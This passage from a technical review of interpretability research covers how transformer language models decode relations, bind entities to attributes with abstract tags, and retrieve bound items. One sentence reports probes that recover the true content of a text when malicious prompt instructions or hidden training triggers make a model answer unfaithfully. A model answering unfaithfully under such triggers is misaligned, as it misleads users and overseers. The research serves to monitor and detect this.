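Hernandez, Wattenberg and colleagues (2023), in *Linearity of Relation Decoding in Transformer Language Models*, looked for the mapping directly. When GPT-J completes "Miles Davis plays the" with "trumpet", its layers turn the activation s at the end of "Miles Davis" into the final activation that produces "trumpet". Call this computation F. It is highly non-linear, but near any particular subject s₀ we can approximate it by

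F(s) ≈ F(s₀) + J(s − s₀) = Js + b, where b = F(s₀) − Js₀.

J is the Jacobian, a matrix of how much each number in the output changes per unit change in each number in s. Averaging J and b over eight subjects gives one matrix W and one vector b for the whole relation. Both are computed from the model's derivatives, without training. With these estimates, the output changes too little from one subject to the next, so Hernandez and colleagues multiply W by a constant β, which gives βWs + b.

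They tested the formula in two ways. Faithfulness is how often it gives the same answer as the model for new subjects. Causality is how often it can be used to change the model's answer. To make GPT-J say that Miles Davis plays the guitar, for example, they took the final activation o′ for a guitarist, subtracted the one for Miles Davis, o, and changed the subject's activation by

Δs = W⁻¹(o′ − o),

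with an approximate inverse of W.

Faithfulness was above 60% for 48% of the 47 relations. No linear method exceeded 6% on the relation between companies and their chief executives. Adding b without multiplying by W was less faithful, so a single offset isn't enough for most relations. Causality scores were higher than faithfulness scores for almost all relations, so an edit can succeed even where the map describes the computation poorly. A successful edit is therefore weaker evidence that the map is accurate than it seems.

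Later papers have found linear maps for more relations. *Relational Linear Properties in Language Models* (2026) reports that relations are largely linear, especially those involving tense. In *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models*, Sakata, Heinzerling and colleagues (2026) fitted maps from a concept to the category above it, such as from Osaka to Japan. They fitted the maps for places using examples from Europe, the Americas and Oceania, and tested them on examples from Asia and Africa. In Llama-3.1-8B, the maps for different domains identified the right category 52% to 93% of the time. Success on unseen continents is good evidence that the maps aren't lists of memorised pairs. But places, people and organisms each needed their own subspace, so the model doesn't seem to use a single map for "belongs to".

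### What the matrix contributes

The formula's success depends partly on β. *Predicting Linear Relational Decodability Without the Relation* (2026) separates the prediction into a constant and a part that depends on the subject:

prediction = (average of F(sᵢ)) + β · (average of Jᵢ(s − sᵢ)),

where the sᵢ are the subjects used to estimate the map. Suppose the constant gives "Paris" a score of 3 and "Tokyo" a score of 1, and the second part adds 1.5β to "Tokyo" when the subject is Japan. With β = 1, "Paris" wins by 3 to 2.5. With β = 2, "Tokyo" wins by 4 to 3. Without scaling, the constant tends to dominate, and the formula gives much the same answer for every subject.

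It is also unclear whether W represents a relation at all. Christ, Csiszárik and colleagues (2025), in *The Structure of Relation Decoding Linear Operators in Large Language Models*, applied each relation's map to the subjects of every other relation. They found that the maps extract broad properties. For instance, the map from a capital city to its country and the map from a dish to its country both extract "country of X". Such a map reads a property from the subject's activation, and earlier layers may have done most of the computation by putting the property there.

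One of Hernandez and colleagues' own experiments supports this. They gave the model prompts that stated a falsehood twice, such as "The capital of England is Oslo", and asked it to complete the sentence a third time. The model gave the true answer only 2% of the time, but the formula recovered it from the subject's activation 54% of the time. The activation for "England" evidently still held "London" even when the model was about to say "Oslo". They also found that the formula worked poorly on the subject's initial token vector, before any layer had added to it.

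### Choosing heads by effect or by similarity

Neither line of work tests whether the network represents "antonym" in the same way wherever the concept occurs. In 2025, Opiełka and colleagues defined this requirement precisely. A representation f is invariant if f(t(x)) = f(x) for any change t to a prompt x that preserves the concept, such as translation.

Opiełka and colleagues used representational similarity analysis, a method from neuroscience, to find attention heads whose outputs come close to depending only on the concept in a prompt. In the 2026 version of their paper, they used 1,050 prompts covering seven concepts in three formats: open-ended English, open-ended French and multiple choice. For each head, they computed the cosine similarity between its outputs on every pair of prompts. The head's score is the rank correlation between these similarities and an ideal table, which has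 1 for pairs with the same concept and 0 for all other pairs. The sum of the top-scoring heads' outputs is a concept vector.

When Opiełka and colleagues patched from one prompt format into another in Llama-3.1-70B, the five heads with the largest causal effects still included one to four of the usual function-vector heads and none of the concept-vector heads. This suggests that the usual practice of patching between prompts in the same format doesn't fully explain why the concept-vector heads barely overlap with the heads that have the largest effects.

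Function vectors from the same type of format had an average cosine similarity of 0.90, compared with 0.55 for concept vectors, so the format largely determines function vectors. In the 2025 experiments, concept vectors for the same concept were only approximately invariant, with a similarity of about 0.8 across languages and 0.7 between open-ended and multiple-choice prompts. Some of this stability is guaranteed because the researchers chose the heads for it, so steering the model with the vectors is a more independent test.

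### Which vectors transfer

For this test, the prompts mix antonym pairs with English–French translations, and the model normally continues with a translation. After "salty", Llama-3.1-70B gave the start of the French translation a probability of 49% and "sweet" 2%. The table shows which tokens gained most when the researchers added antonym vectors taken from different prompts.

| Source of the vector | Function vector | Concept vector |
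|---|---|---|
| Open-ended English | "sweet", +56 points | "sweet", +49 |
| Open-ended French | "su", +31; "dou", +27 | "sweet", +54 |
| Multiple choice | An opening bracket, +53 | "sweet", +35 |

The function vector from French prompts promotes what look like the beginnings of "sucré" and "doux", French words for "sweet". The function vector from multiple-choice prompts promotes the bracket that comes before the letter of an option. Each reproduces the format of its prompts along with the concept. Concept vectors from English prompts also made the model produce Spanish antonyms when applied to Spanish prompts. They seem to specify the relation, while the prompt determines the language.

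This is one example at the most favourable layer, and the 2025 results were less encouraging. Concept vectors from French prompts worked as well as those from English ones, but both concept and function vectors from multiple-choice prompts had hardly any effect. Concept vectors also did poorly on prompts without examples. With function vectors, the 8-billion-parameter Llama produced the antonym about 50% of the time and the 70-billion-parameter one 58%, compared with 14% and 2% with concept vectors.

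Function vectors transfer better than the table suggests when only the wording of the prompt changes. *Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026) tested them in Llama-3.1-8B on every ordered pair of eight templates. Accuracy for antonyms was 74% both within and across templates, and accuracy for capitals fell only from 67% within templates to 63% across them. Multiple choice may be different because the model has to select an answer from the prompt instead of generating one. Function vectors still clustered by format when the model had to answer with the word itself, so the answer letters are not the reason. *Do different prompting methods yield a common task representation in language models?* (2025) extended Todd and colleagues' method from examples to other kinds of task prompt. According to Opiełka and colleagues, that paper found that different ways of prompting produce different causal representations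 of the same task.

### How the choice of test favours an account

Restoring the right answer to a shuffled prompt requires everything that goes into the answer, including its language and format, so ranking heads by causal effect favours those that carry the format as well as the concept. A researcher who relies on this ranking will find no single vector for "antonym" and may conclude that the concept is a circuit. Ranking heads by similarity instead gives a fairly stable vector, which may lead the researcher to conclude that the concept is a direction, even though the network may make little use of that vector.

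Opiełka and colleagues suggest that the concept-vector heads may detect the relation and pass it to the function-vector heads, which carry it out, or that they may be a separate backup. We could test this by adding a concept vector while holding the function-vector heads at their base values. If the vector then has no effect, it acts through those heads.

A network can also apply a relation without any stable vector for it. For "previous" and "next", no head in the 2025 experiments scored above 0.16 for similarity, while the highest score for verbal concepts such as antonyms was 0.75. Yet the larger Llama gave the previous or next item in familiar lists, such as the days of the week, with 98% accuracy. Its accuracy on puzzles that use "next" fell from 35% with the normal alphabet to zero with a heavily shuffled one, so it may have learned each familiar sequence separately.

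### Evidence for a mapping

A label only selects a function, which other components then carry out. A mapping takes the subject's activation to the object's, so we should be able to compute the answer without those components. Function vectors fail this test because they have almost no effect in late layers. Hernandez and colleagues' formula passes it for about half of their relations, but this shows only that the formula agrees with the network, not that the network computes the answer the same way.

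Swapping the relation between two prompts, as in the earlier example where "big" becomes "grand", can't show whether the network holds the relation as a label for "translate into French" or as a mapping that translates, because both would produce "grand".

A claim about a mapping also needs a control that removes only the mapping. *When a Conceptor Complement Becomes Gain* (Razdan and Balamurugan, 2026) studies a steering method that moves activations away from an average, amplifies the movement and filters it with a fitted matrix. Removing only the matrix changed 285 of 480 responses but did not significantly change the strength of the targeted traits in any of twelve settings. Comparing the steered model only with the unsteered one would have made the effects of the other two parts look like effects of the matrix. For relations, the equivalent control keeps b and β and replaces W with the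 matrix from a related relation. For example, the matrices for "capital of" and "largest city of" should give Canberra and Sydney for Australia. If both give the same city, they capture a broader property.

We can also ask whether the mapping preserves structure. *Emergent Analogical Reasoning in Transformers* treats an analogy as a functor, which maps the relations between items as well as the items themselves. If two items in one category are related, their counterparts in the other category should have the corresponding relation. In the transformers studied, analogical reasoning emerges when the transformations for different categories become geometrically aligned. Separately memorised pairs wouldn't need to have this structure.

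Invented relations would directly test whether a function vector carries a function or only a label that triggers one. Suppose we extract a function vector from examples that follow a made-up rule, one the network can't have learned in training. If adding this vector to a prompt without examples makes the network apply the rule to new words, the vector must carry some of the rule itself, because a label can trigger only a function that the network already has. The words have to be new because a vector could store a few arbitrary pairs without containing a mapping that extends to other words.

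## Binding identifiers: how a model tracks which attribute belongs to which entity

A prompt can state relations that no model could have learned in training, such as where two invented people live. *How Do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?* (Feng and Steinhardt, 2023) studies how models keep track of such relations. In one of its prompts, Alice lives in the capital of France and Bob lives in the capital of Thailand, and the model has to name Bob's city. The model learned in training that Bangkok is the capital of Thailand, but only the prompt connects Bob with Thailand, so the model has to hold that connection in its activations.

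The binding problem is how a model tracks which attribute belongs to which entity. If we exchange the two countries, the prompt contains the same names and countries, but the right answer changes to "Paris". The vectors for "Alice", "Bob", "France" and "Thailand" would be the same in both cases, so a model that stored only these four vectors could not distinguish the two prompts. It must also represent the relation that pairs each name with its country.

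### A tag shared by entity and attribute

The model could build a single vector for "Bob lives in Thailand" and store it at one token. Feng and Steinhardt propose a different solution, which works like a cloakroom. The number on a ticket has nothing to do with the coat, and is useful only because the coat has the same number. As a causal model, their hypothesis has four rules:

1. Give each pair an abstract tag, its binding ID, which doesn't depend on the words. Alice and France get tag 0, and Bob and Thailand get tag 1.
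2. Store the entity and its tag in the activation at the entity's token.
3. Store the attribute and its tag in the activation at the attribute's token.
4. To answer a question about an entity, find the attribute with the same tag.

They ran most of their tests on LLaMA-30B, a predecessor of the Llama-2 models.

### Swapping and moving activations

If the hypothesis is right, the only information in the activation at "France" that matters to the answer is the country and tag 0. Feng and Steinhardt call this property factorizability. They tested it by replacing the base's activation at "France" with the activation at "Italy" from a source prompt that begins with Carol in Italy. They did this at every layer and kept the activations at the other names and countries fixed. The new activation should contain Italy and tag 0, which is Alice's tag, so the model should now answer that Alice lives in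 Rome. If the activation instead recorded that Italy goes with Carol, the model shouldn't answer Rome when asked about Alice.

The model gave the new city a high probability, as the tag hypothesis predicts. When the researchers replaced both the name and the country, the model answered a question about the new person with the new city. For a question about the old person, whose name was no longer in the context activations, it gave all the candidates roughly equal probabilities.

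The model might be following a simpler rule that would also explain these results, which is to pick the country that comes right after the person's name. To rule this out, Feng and Steinhardt changed the apparent positions of the activations. LLaMA encodes position inside its attention heads, by rotating queries and keys through an angle that depends on the token's place in the text, so researchers can change where an activation appears to be without changing the activation itself. When Feng and Steinhardt moved the two names past each other in small steps until they had swapped places, the model's answers hardly changed. Moving a country to a later position made it a slightly more likely answer, and equally so whichever person the question was about. The accuracies below correct for this bias.

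This test doesn't rule out that a tag encodes which pair came first, because the model had computed the activations in the original order before the researchers moved them.

### Changing only the tag

The next test assumes that the model attaches a tag by adding a vector:

activation at entity e = f_E(e) + b_E(k)

activation at attribute a = f_A(a) + b_A(k)

Here f is the vector for the content and b is the vector for tag k. The same tag can have different vectors on names and countries.

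The activation at the second country minus the activation at the first, averaged over 500 prompts, gives b_A(1) − b_A(0), because the contributions of the countries cancel out. Adding this difference to the activation at "France" and subtracting it from the activation at "Thailand" swaps their tags without changing the countries. The same procedure works for the names. The table shows how often the model still gave the answer that the original prompt supports.

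| Tags exchanged | Question about the first person | Question about the second person |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99% | 100% |
| The countries' | 0% | 3% |
| The names' | 0% | 1% |
| Both | 97% | 99% |

A score near zero means the model consistently gave the other person's city. If the edits had only damaged the activations, the model would have guessed and been right about half the time. The last row is even better evidence. After both exchanges, Alice and France each have tag 1, so they match again and the model gives its original answer again. Random vectors of the same length left accuracy at 97% or above.

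The researchers computed these vectors by averaging, so the size of the effect can't come from a training objective, as it can with distributed alignment search.

The tags also affect reasoning that uses the pairs. In a harder task, the prompt says where two people live. The question then gives the favourite colour of the resident of each of several cities and asks which colour one of the two people likes. LLaMA-65B answered 73% and 79% of these questions correctly, depending on which person they were about. Exchanging one set of tags reduced accuracy to 24–28%, and exchanging both sets restored it to 71% and 77%.

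### How general the tags are

To test whether different tasks share the same tags, Feng and Steinhardt erased the tags from prompts with three people and three countries, then added tag differences they had estimated on another task. Random guessing among the three countries would be right 33% of the time.

| Task that supplied the tags | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| The same task | 88% |
| All the names first, then all the countries | 87% |
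| Foods that people like | 80% |
| Colours of shapes | 71% |
| Occupations described in short biographies | 47% |
| None (random vectors) | 31% |

The biographies probably did worst because each attribute is about a sentence long, while the method takes its vectors from a single token. In the second row, names and countries are not next to each other, so the tag can't simply mark words from the same clause. Tags had the expected effect in every sufficiently large LLaMA and Pythia model, and the effect grew with model size.

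The model isn't limited to a fixed list of tags either. In LLaMA-13B, Feng and Steinhardt replaced the tags of two pairs with new ones, made by mixing tag differences from prompts with three pairs. Accuracy was near 50% when the two new tags were close together and high when they were far apart, even for mixtures well outside the range of the original tags. Apparently, any two points in this subspace can serve as tags if the model can distinguish them.

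Feng and Steinhardt also found a task in which the model doesn't use tags. They gave Tulu-13B, a version of LLaMA trained to follow instructions, multiple-choice options such as "C: Negative" and "A: Positive", followed by a film review to classify. They copied in activations from a prompt with the two labels reversed, but only at the last part of each option word and the space after it, where the tokens are identical in both prompts. If the model used tags, the content and tags there would also be identical, and the swap would do nothing. But it almost completely reversed the model's choice of label. The activation at the option must therefore contain the label itself, so one vector holds the pair. Because the tests can detect this kind of storage, their results for people and countries are more convincing.

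### Tags as order of mention

Dai, Heinzerling and Inui (2024), in *Representational Analysis of Binding in Language Models*, found a more specific interpretation of the tag. They gave Llama-2-7B lists of seven objects in seven boxes, beginning with coffee in Box Z, a stone in Box M and a map in Box H, and examined the activation at the box's letter in the question. Using principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which activations vary most, they found a direction at layer 8 that sorts the boxes by the order in which they were mentioned.

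Moving the activation for Box Z along this direction changed the answer from "coffee" to "stone", and moving it twice as far changed it to "map". Some steps skipped an object or repeated one, because each place in the order covers a range of values. After three steps, the most common answer across the prompts was the object three places later.

With the settings that Dai and colleagues used, the formula also multiplies the activation's existing coordinate by four before adding the steps, so it may create values that no prompt would produce. A second kind of edit, which used the average difference between the first box and a later one, had similar effects.

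Dai and colleagues separated order of mention from position in the text by putting filler phrases of various lengths in front of the list. The coordinate still correlated strongly with the order of the boxes and hardly at all with the number of extra words. They also rewrote the lists so that the objects and boxes were unrelated, as in a scene where an apple is in one place and Box E is somewhere else. The coordinates of each object and the box it had been paired with correlated only slightly less than before. The direction therefore mainly encodes order, whether or not the text states a relation.

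They analysed only activations in the question, so it is unclear whether the tags that Feng and Steinhardt edited in the context also encode order. Order can't be the only cue, since *Mixing Mechanisms* (2025) reports other kinds of signal alongside it.

### Reading out propositions

If tags show what belongs together, a researcher should be able to read whole statements from a model's activations. Feng, Russell and Steinhardt (2024) tried this with Tulu-2-13B in *Monitoring Latent World States in Language Models with Propositional Probes*. Each text describes two people and gives each a country, an occupation and a food. Linear probes first identify the names, countries, occupations and foods at individual tokens. Then, for each attribute, the method picks the name whose tag matches best.

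To measure the match, they look for a matrix H such that

b_E(k)ᵀ H b_A(k′)

is high only when k and k′ are the same tag. They estimate H by erasing the tags and checking which changes restore them. Moving the tags of both names to their midpoint, and doing the same for the countries, leaves the model guessing, so the average probability F of the right answer is 0.5. They then push the two names apart by adding a vector x to one and subtracting it from the other, and push the countries apart in the same way with a vector y.

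If only the names move, the countries still share a tag and the model has nothing to match. F can rise only when both move, in directions that go together. To a first approximation,

F(x, y) = 0.5 + xᵀHy,

so H is the matrix of second derivatives of F with respect to x and y. The directions in which H is strongest form the binding subspace.

Feng and colleagues chose this method over distributed alignment search because they wanted to find every direction the model can use for binding, not only those that vary in a simple set of training prompts. But a search this broad could also find dormant directions, like the one in Makelov and colleagues' three-neuron network. Feng and colleagues tested the subspace with an interchange intervention. When they swapped two people's values in it, the model swapped their attributes. This also worked with three people, although the researchers had computed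 H from prompts with two.

They built the probes from simple English templates and tested them on short stories and their Spanish translations. They scored each set of decoded statements by its overlap with the true set, and the probes came within 10% of the score from asking the model directly. In tests with malicious instructions in the prompt, hidden triggers from training, and gender bias, the decoded statements remained faithful to the text even when the model's answers did not.

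The results show that the right pairing was still recoverable, but not that the model would normally have relied on it. They therefore don't establish that the model represented the situation accurately and then misreported it. There may also be no single representation of the whole situation. *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* (2026) reports that in Llama-3.1-70B, the final token's residual stream doesn't consistently encode the overall state after a series of changes. The parts of that state could still be spread over earlier tokens, which is where propositional probes are applied.

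### Several relations for one entity

Propositional probes infer the relation from the type of attribute, so a country always means "lives in". This fails if a text says that Jose was born in Austin and lives in Berlin. Both cities belong to Jose, so a tag that only identifies Jose can't distinguish his birthplace from his home.

In *Cell-Based Representation of Relational Binding in Language Models*, Dai, Heinzerling and Inui (2026) looked for two indices at each attribute, one for the entity and one for the relation. In Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B, a regression with two to five directions recovered both indices almost perfectly from middle-layer activations. The attributes form a rough grid when plotted along the first two directions, with entities along one axis and relations along the other.

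To test whether the models use the grid, the researchers asked questions by example. If the text says that Sean comes from Phoenix and now lives in Perm, the question might be "Sean to Perm, Jose to?" The model has to take the relation from "Perm" and the entity from "Jose". When the researchers moved the activation at "Berlin" across the grid, the model favoured "Berlin" most with the activation in Berlin's own cell. Shifting the relation index at the example city made the original answer less likely and the answer for the next relation more likely. Equally strong changes in random directions had little or no effect on accuracy.

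The relation index reflects more than order, because attributes with similar relations, such as "works as" and "serves as", have similar coordinates. The grid's position also differs by topic. The researchers could use one topic's regression to read another topic's grid after adding a correction, but they estimated the correction separately for each cell. The correction therefore already contains information about the indices it helps to predict, so the improvement alone is weak evidence of a shared structure.

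### How tags emerge in training

Li and Webb (2026), in *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, trained small networks from scratch to find out what makes them develop abstract tags. In their main task, a network receives three arbitrary tokens in the pattern ABA or ABB, followed by two new tokens, and must complete the new sequence in the same pattern. They computed an average vector for each rule and swapped the two vectors at the third token. The flip rate is how often this swap makes the network give the other rule's answer.

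The flip rate depended on how varied the training data was. With a vocabulary of 100 tokens and two rules, the networks solved new examples but flipped only 5% of the time, so they must have been using some other method. With ten rules and the same vocabulary, the flip rate was 95%. With two rules, it was close to 100% for vocabularies of 500 or more. The small-vocabulary networks also reached high flip rates, but long after they had learned to answer correctly.

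The second task is binding. A network sees two entity-attribute pairs and then one of the entities, as in "Alice friendly Bob tall Bob", and must answer "tall". The real data uses arbitrary tokens in new pairings, so memorising facts about particular words doesn't help. Li and Webb averaged the activations at the final token separately for prompts that ask about the first pair and prompts that ask about the second. They computed these averages with half of the entities and tested them on the other half. Subtracting one average and adding the other made the network give the other entity's attribute 100% of the time. The vectors therefore don't depend on particular entities, although the network may have seen the test entities during training.

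The flip rate fell to 23% when the vocabulary had only five tokens, which allows at most 800 different prompts. It fell to 44% when every token appeared only as an entity or only as an attribute during training. A network of only MLP layers, with no attention, also reached 100%. Li and Webb conclude that varied data matters more than architecture.

That conclusion is better supported for the flip rate than for binding IDs. In these prompts, the two attributes are always the second and fourth tokens. The vector at the final token could encode the rule "copy the fourth token", and exchanging the averages would have the same effect even if the attributes carried no tags. Feng and Steinhardt ruled out such a rule in LLaMA by moving the activations, but exchanging the averages can't rule it out here. The doubt is greatest for the MLP network, which receives the whole sequence as one long vector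 and has separate weights for each position. Li and Webb leave open how the MLP implements the mechanism.

### Where the relation is held

The tags fit the vector account well because they are added to the content, they occupy a subspace, and researchers can move them from one task to another. But no tag contains the information that Alice lives in France. When Feng and Steinhardt exchanged the tags on both the names and the countries, all four activations changed but the answers stayed the same. The model's answer depends on whether two tags match, as the mapping account predicts for a relation. Lepori and colleagues found something similar in vision transformers, which could classify two objects as the same after both received a blend of real colours.

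The lists of unrelated objects and boxes support this view. Their order coordinates still matched, so a probe that relied on them could detect a relation that wasn't in the text. The coordinates are evidence of binding only when the model uses them to look up the answer to a question.

The comparison itself needs a circuit, and this is the least understood part. Feng and Steinhardt suggest that certain attention heads compare the tags. With query and key matrices W_Q and W_K, a head's attention score for two activations x and y is

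xᵀ(W_QᵀW_K)y,

which has the same form as the match under H. In their small transformer, Li and Webb traced the retrieval of the tag mainly to two heads in the first layer, while many heads in later layers helped to retrieve the attribute. For the large models, H describes only how the answers respond to changes in the tags. If particular heads do the matching, their query and key matrices should pair the same directions as H, and holding their attention fixed should stop an exchange of tags from changing the answer.

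## Competing mechanisms for retrieving bound entities

If a model finds Bob's city by matching tags, the question must supply something that picks out Bob's pair. It could be the pair's place in the list, Bob's name or a reference to the answer itself. All of these normally lead to the same city, so we need a swap that makes them lead to different cities.

### Three routes to one answer

*Mixing Mechanisms* (Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger, 2025) compares three hypotheses about what the model holds at the last token just before it retrieves an answer. For example, the prompt might be "Ann loves pie, Joe loves jam, Sue loves tea and Tim loves ale. What does Tim love?"

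- Positional mechanism: the model holds the number of the pair that contains Tim, which is 4, and retrieves the item in the fourth pair.
- Lexical mechanism: the model holds "Tim" and retrieves the item bound to Tim.
- Reflexive mechanism: the model holds a pointer to "ale" and retrieves "ale" if it can find it in the text.

The reflexive mechanism is useful for questions like "Who loves ale?", which a lexical lookup can't answer. The lookup would need the activation at "Tim" to contain "ale", but this kind of transformer reads from left to right and "ale" comes after "Tim". The activation at "ale" can, however, contain a pointer back to "Tim". When "ale" appears again in the question, the model can retrieve this pointer and follow it.

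To separate the mechanisms, we use the prompt about Tim as the base. The source is "Joe loves tea, Ann loves ale, Tim loves pie and Sue loves jam. What does Joe love?" We replace the base's activation at the last token with the source's, and each hypothesis predicts a different answer:

| What the model uses from the swapped activation | Value on the source | Answer on the base |
|---|---|---|
| Position | First pair | Pie |
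| Name | Joe | Jam |
| Pointer to the answer | Tea | Tea |
| Nothing | – | Ale |

The output "tea" is ambiguous, because the activation might already contain the answer rather than a pointer to it. Gur-Arieh and colleagues therefore repeated the test with a source whose answer, such as "cod", doesn't occur in the base. If the activation contained the answer, the model would still output "cod", but a pointer couldn't produce "cod" because the base has no such word to retrieve. The model didn't answer "cod" when they intervened at their chosen layer, but it did when they intervened one layer later, so the pointer forms before the model retrieves the answer.

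This is whole-state patching, so training can't have inflated the effects.

### Position works best at the ends of a list

The researchers used ten tasks, including one about objects in boxes and one about musicians and their instruments. They tested nine Gemma, Qwen and Llama models, with 2 to 72 billion parameters, on two of the tasks, and tested two of those models, Gemma-2-2B and Qwen2.5-7B, on all ten. Most prompts listed 20 groups of two or three items.

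The pattern was similar throughout. When the source pointed to the first or last group, the positional mechanism determined almost every answer. In the middle of the list, it determined only about 20% of Gemma-2-2B's answers, and the other two mechanisms had more influence. The lexical mechanism dominated when the question asked for the last item in a group, and the reflexive mechanism dominated when it asked for the first, as expected from the left-to-right constraint.

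Many of the remaining answers matched none of the predictions but came from groups near the predicted position. The middle groups therefore still carry a positional signal, but an imprecise one. A classifier could easily tell the activations for the first and last groups apart, while those for the middle groups overlapped, and overlapped more in longer lists. This overlap explains why the model confuses neighbouring groups, but not why it encodes their positions so poorly.

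The number of groups matters more than the length of the text. When Gur-Arieh and colleagues added filler sentences to make shorter lists as long as the 20-group lists, the results hardly changed. But with about 10,000 tokens of filler, the lexical mechanism weakened, and positional information almost disappeared from the first half of the list, apart from the first group. The researchers suggest that this may help explain why language models tend to miss information in the middle of long prompts.

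The blurring also fits the earlier bucketing result for Gemma-2-2B-Instruct, where the hypothesis of retrieval by position failed in the middle of the list.

Blocking attention gives separate evidence for the lexical and reflexive routes. In the task with boxes, the researchers stopped the repeated item in the question from attending to its earlier occurrence and the token after it. When the answer depended on a reflexive pointer, this reduced Gemma-2-2B's accuracy to 6%. When the model could use the lexical route, its accuracy stayed at 90% even when the item in the question couldn't attend to any of the listed items. This makes sense because the question already contains the name needed for a lexical lookup, whereas the model has to get a reflexive pointer from the list.

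### Combining the three

Gur-Arieh and colleagues combined the mechanisms into one causal model. Let p, l and r be the groups picked out by position, name and pointer. The score for group i is

score(i) = w_pos · N(i; p, σ²) + w_lex(l) · [i = l] + w_ref(r) · [i = r].

N is a bell curve centred on p, and its width σ depends on p, so the positional signal can be blurrier for middle positions. Each square bracket is 1 if the equation inside it is true and 0 otherwise. In the example with Tim, p, l and r are 1, 2 and 3, so pie gets the peak of the bell curve, jam gets the lexical weight and tea gets the reflexive weight. Jam and tea also get a little from the curve.

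The researchers fitted the weights to the results of swaps in Gemma-2-2B, with 150 swaps for each of the 8,000 combinations of p, l and r. They then compared predicted and actual probabilities on combinations they had held out. The measure is 1 minus the Jensen–Shannon divergence, so a perfect match scores 1. These are the results for the task about musicians, by the place of the requested item in its group:

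| Causal model | First | Middle | Last |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three mechanisms | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.94 |
| Without position | 0.67 | 0.68 | 0.67 |
| Without the lexical mechanism | 0.94 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| Without the reflexive mechanism | 0.69 | 0.87 | 0.92 |
| Blurred position only | 0.69 | 0.84 | 0.74 |
| Exact position only | 0.42 | 0.46 | 0.45 |
| Equal probabilities | 0.44 | 0.57 | 0.49 |

The paper contrasts the full model's average of 0.95 with the 0.44 for exact position, which it calls the prevailing view. A good part of that improvement comes from blurring the position, and the rest comes from the other two mechanisms. The paper summarizes the result as "95% agreement", but the score compares probabilities averaged over 150 swaps and spread over only the 20 candidate answers. It doesn't mean that the causal model predicts 95% of individual answers.

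The formula adds three separate terms, so it also leaves out some interactions between the signals. In the network, the lexical signal gets stronger when it points near the positional one and weaker when it points near the reflexive one. The good fit suggests that these interactions matter little on average.

### Pointers and lookbacks

The three mechanisms differ in what the last token holds, but all of them must use it to retrieve the answer. *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* (Prakash, Shapira and colleagues, 2025) calls this step a lookback. Earlier in the text, the model copies a reference, such as "first character", to two places. One copy, the address, goes to a token that also holds useful content, the payload. The other copy, the pointer, goes to a later token where the model will need the payload. Attention at the later token matches the pointer with the address and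 brings the payload forward.

This arrangement suits a model that reads a story before the question, because the model can label the information in advance and then retrieve only what the question requires.

The researchers tested the account on stories in which two characters each fill a container with a drink, and the language model must say what one of them believes a container holds. They studied Llama-3-70B-Instruct in most detail and also reported results for two other models. Their causal model numbers the characters, containers and drinks by order of mention and uses two lookbacks. The first uses the character and container to find the right drink's number, and the second uses that number to fetch the drink's name.

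Suppose a prompt says that Bob fills a bottle with beer and then Carla fills a cup with coffee, and asks what Carla believes the cup contains. The correct answer is "coffee". In the source prompt, Carla comes first and fills the cup with tea. If the last token holds a pointer to the second drink, swapping in the source's activation should make it point to the first drink and change the answer to "beer". If the token already holds the drink's name, the swap should change the answer to "tea". In Llama, swaps between layers 34 and 52 produced "beer", and swaps after layer 56 produced "tea". "Beer" is the stronger evidence because it isn't the correct answer to either prompt.

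To find the addresses, the researchers used a source with the same two sentences in reverse order. They replaced the activation at each drink with the activation at the same word in the source, which changed the drink's address but not the word. When they did this between layers 33 and 38, the model switched to the other drink. The activation at a drink therefore holds references to its character and container.

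To test where these references come from, the researchers swapped the activations at the characters and containers. According to the causal model, this swap alone should change nothing, because the pointer and the address would change together. The researchers therefore kept the activations at the drinks fixed so that only the pointer changed. The answer then switched when they made the swap at layers between 20 and 34, much as exchanging only one set of binding IDs had changed the answers in LLaMA.

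They found that the model uses a third lookback when the story says that one character can see the other. To test this, they took activations from a source story, where the character in the question can see the other one, and swapped them into a base story, where she can't. The swap works if the model's answer changes from "unknown" to the drink. Swapping the activations at the sentence about who can see whom worked in layers 10 to 23, and swapping those at the question worked after layer 31. In between, neither swap worked alone, but swapping both did. We would expect this if the sentence holds an address and the question holds a pointer, because changing only one of them creates a mismatch. The results are consistent with this lookback fetching the other character's number, but stories with only two characters can't settle whether it does.

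Each experiment used 80 cases that the model had answered correctly. The stories also suit the positional mechanism, since every character comes either first or last. The results are good evidence for the lookback as a general procedure, but can't show that the reference is always a position.

*One mechanism for many mental spaces* (2026) also concludes that models reread a binding from its source when they need it. In its test, two entities each had one colour in reality and another in a painting. At an entity's token, that entity's colours were only slightly easier to decode than the other entity's, and the difference disappeared after about 16 filler sentences. This is evidence against a lasting record at that token, although a decoding test could miss a record stored in another form.

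### Models that handle position differently

All nine models in *Mixing Mechanisms* use rotary position encoding, the same rotation of queries and keys as in LLaMA, in every layer. Many newer models, here called hybrids, vary the encoding between layers. In *Shifting Mechanisms*, Enouen and Galhotra (2026) ran the same kind of swap on 13 models with the standard design and nine hybrids, using 29 versions of the ten tasks. Position was the most common of the three mechanisms in all 13 standard models and in none of the hybrids.

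These are the percentages of swaps with each outcome in five of the models. "Other" means an answer that none of the mechanisms predicts.

| Model | Design | Positional | Lexical | Reflexive | Other | No effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 72B | Standard | 46 | 8 | 16 | 22 | 7 |
| Llama-3.1 8B | Standard | 24 | 23 | 17 | 27 | 8 |
| Command R7B | Hybrid | 22 | 24 | 18 | 31 | 6 |
| Gemma-3 27B | Hybrid | 21 | 20 | 43 | 15 | 2 |
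| Gemma-4 12B | Hybrid | 13 | 15 | 25 | 7 | 40 |

The standard and hybrid models nearly overlap, as Llama-3.1 8B and Command R7B hardly differ. In nine of the 13 standard models, the lexical and reflexive mechanisms together also explained more answers than position did. However, if most of the "other" answers come from entity groups near the predicted position, as they did in *Mixing Mechanisms*, these figures understate the role of position. Counting these answers as positional would widen the gap between standard and hybrid models, because they make up an average of 31% of outcomes in standard models and 21% in hybrids.

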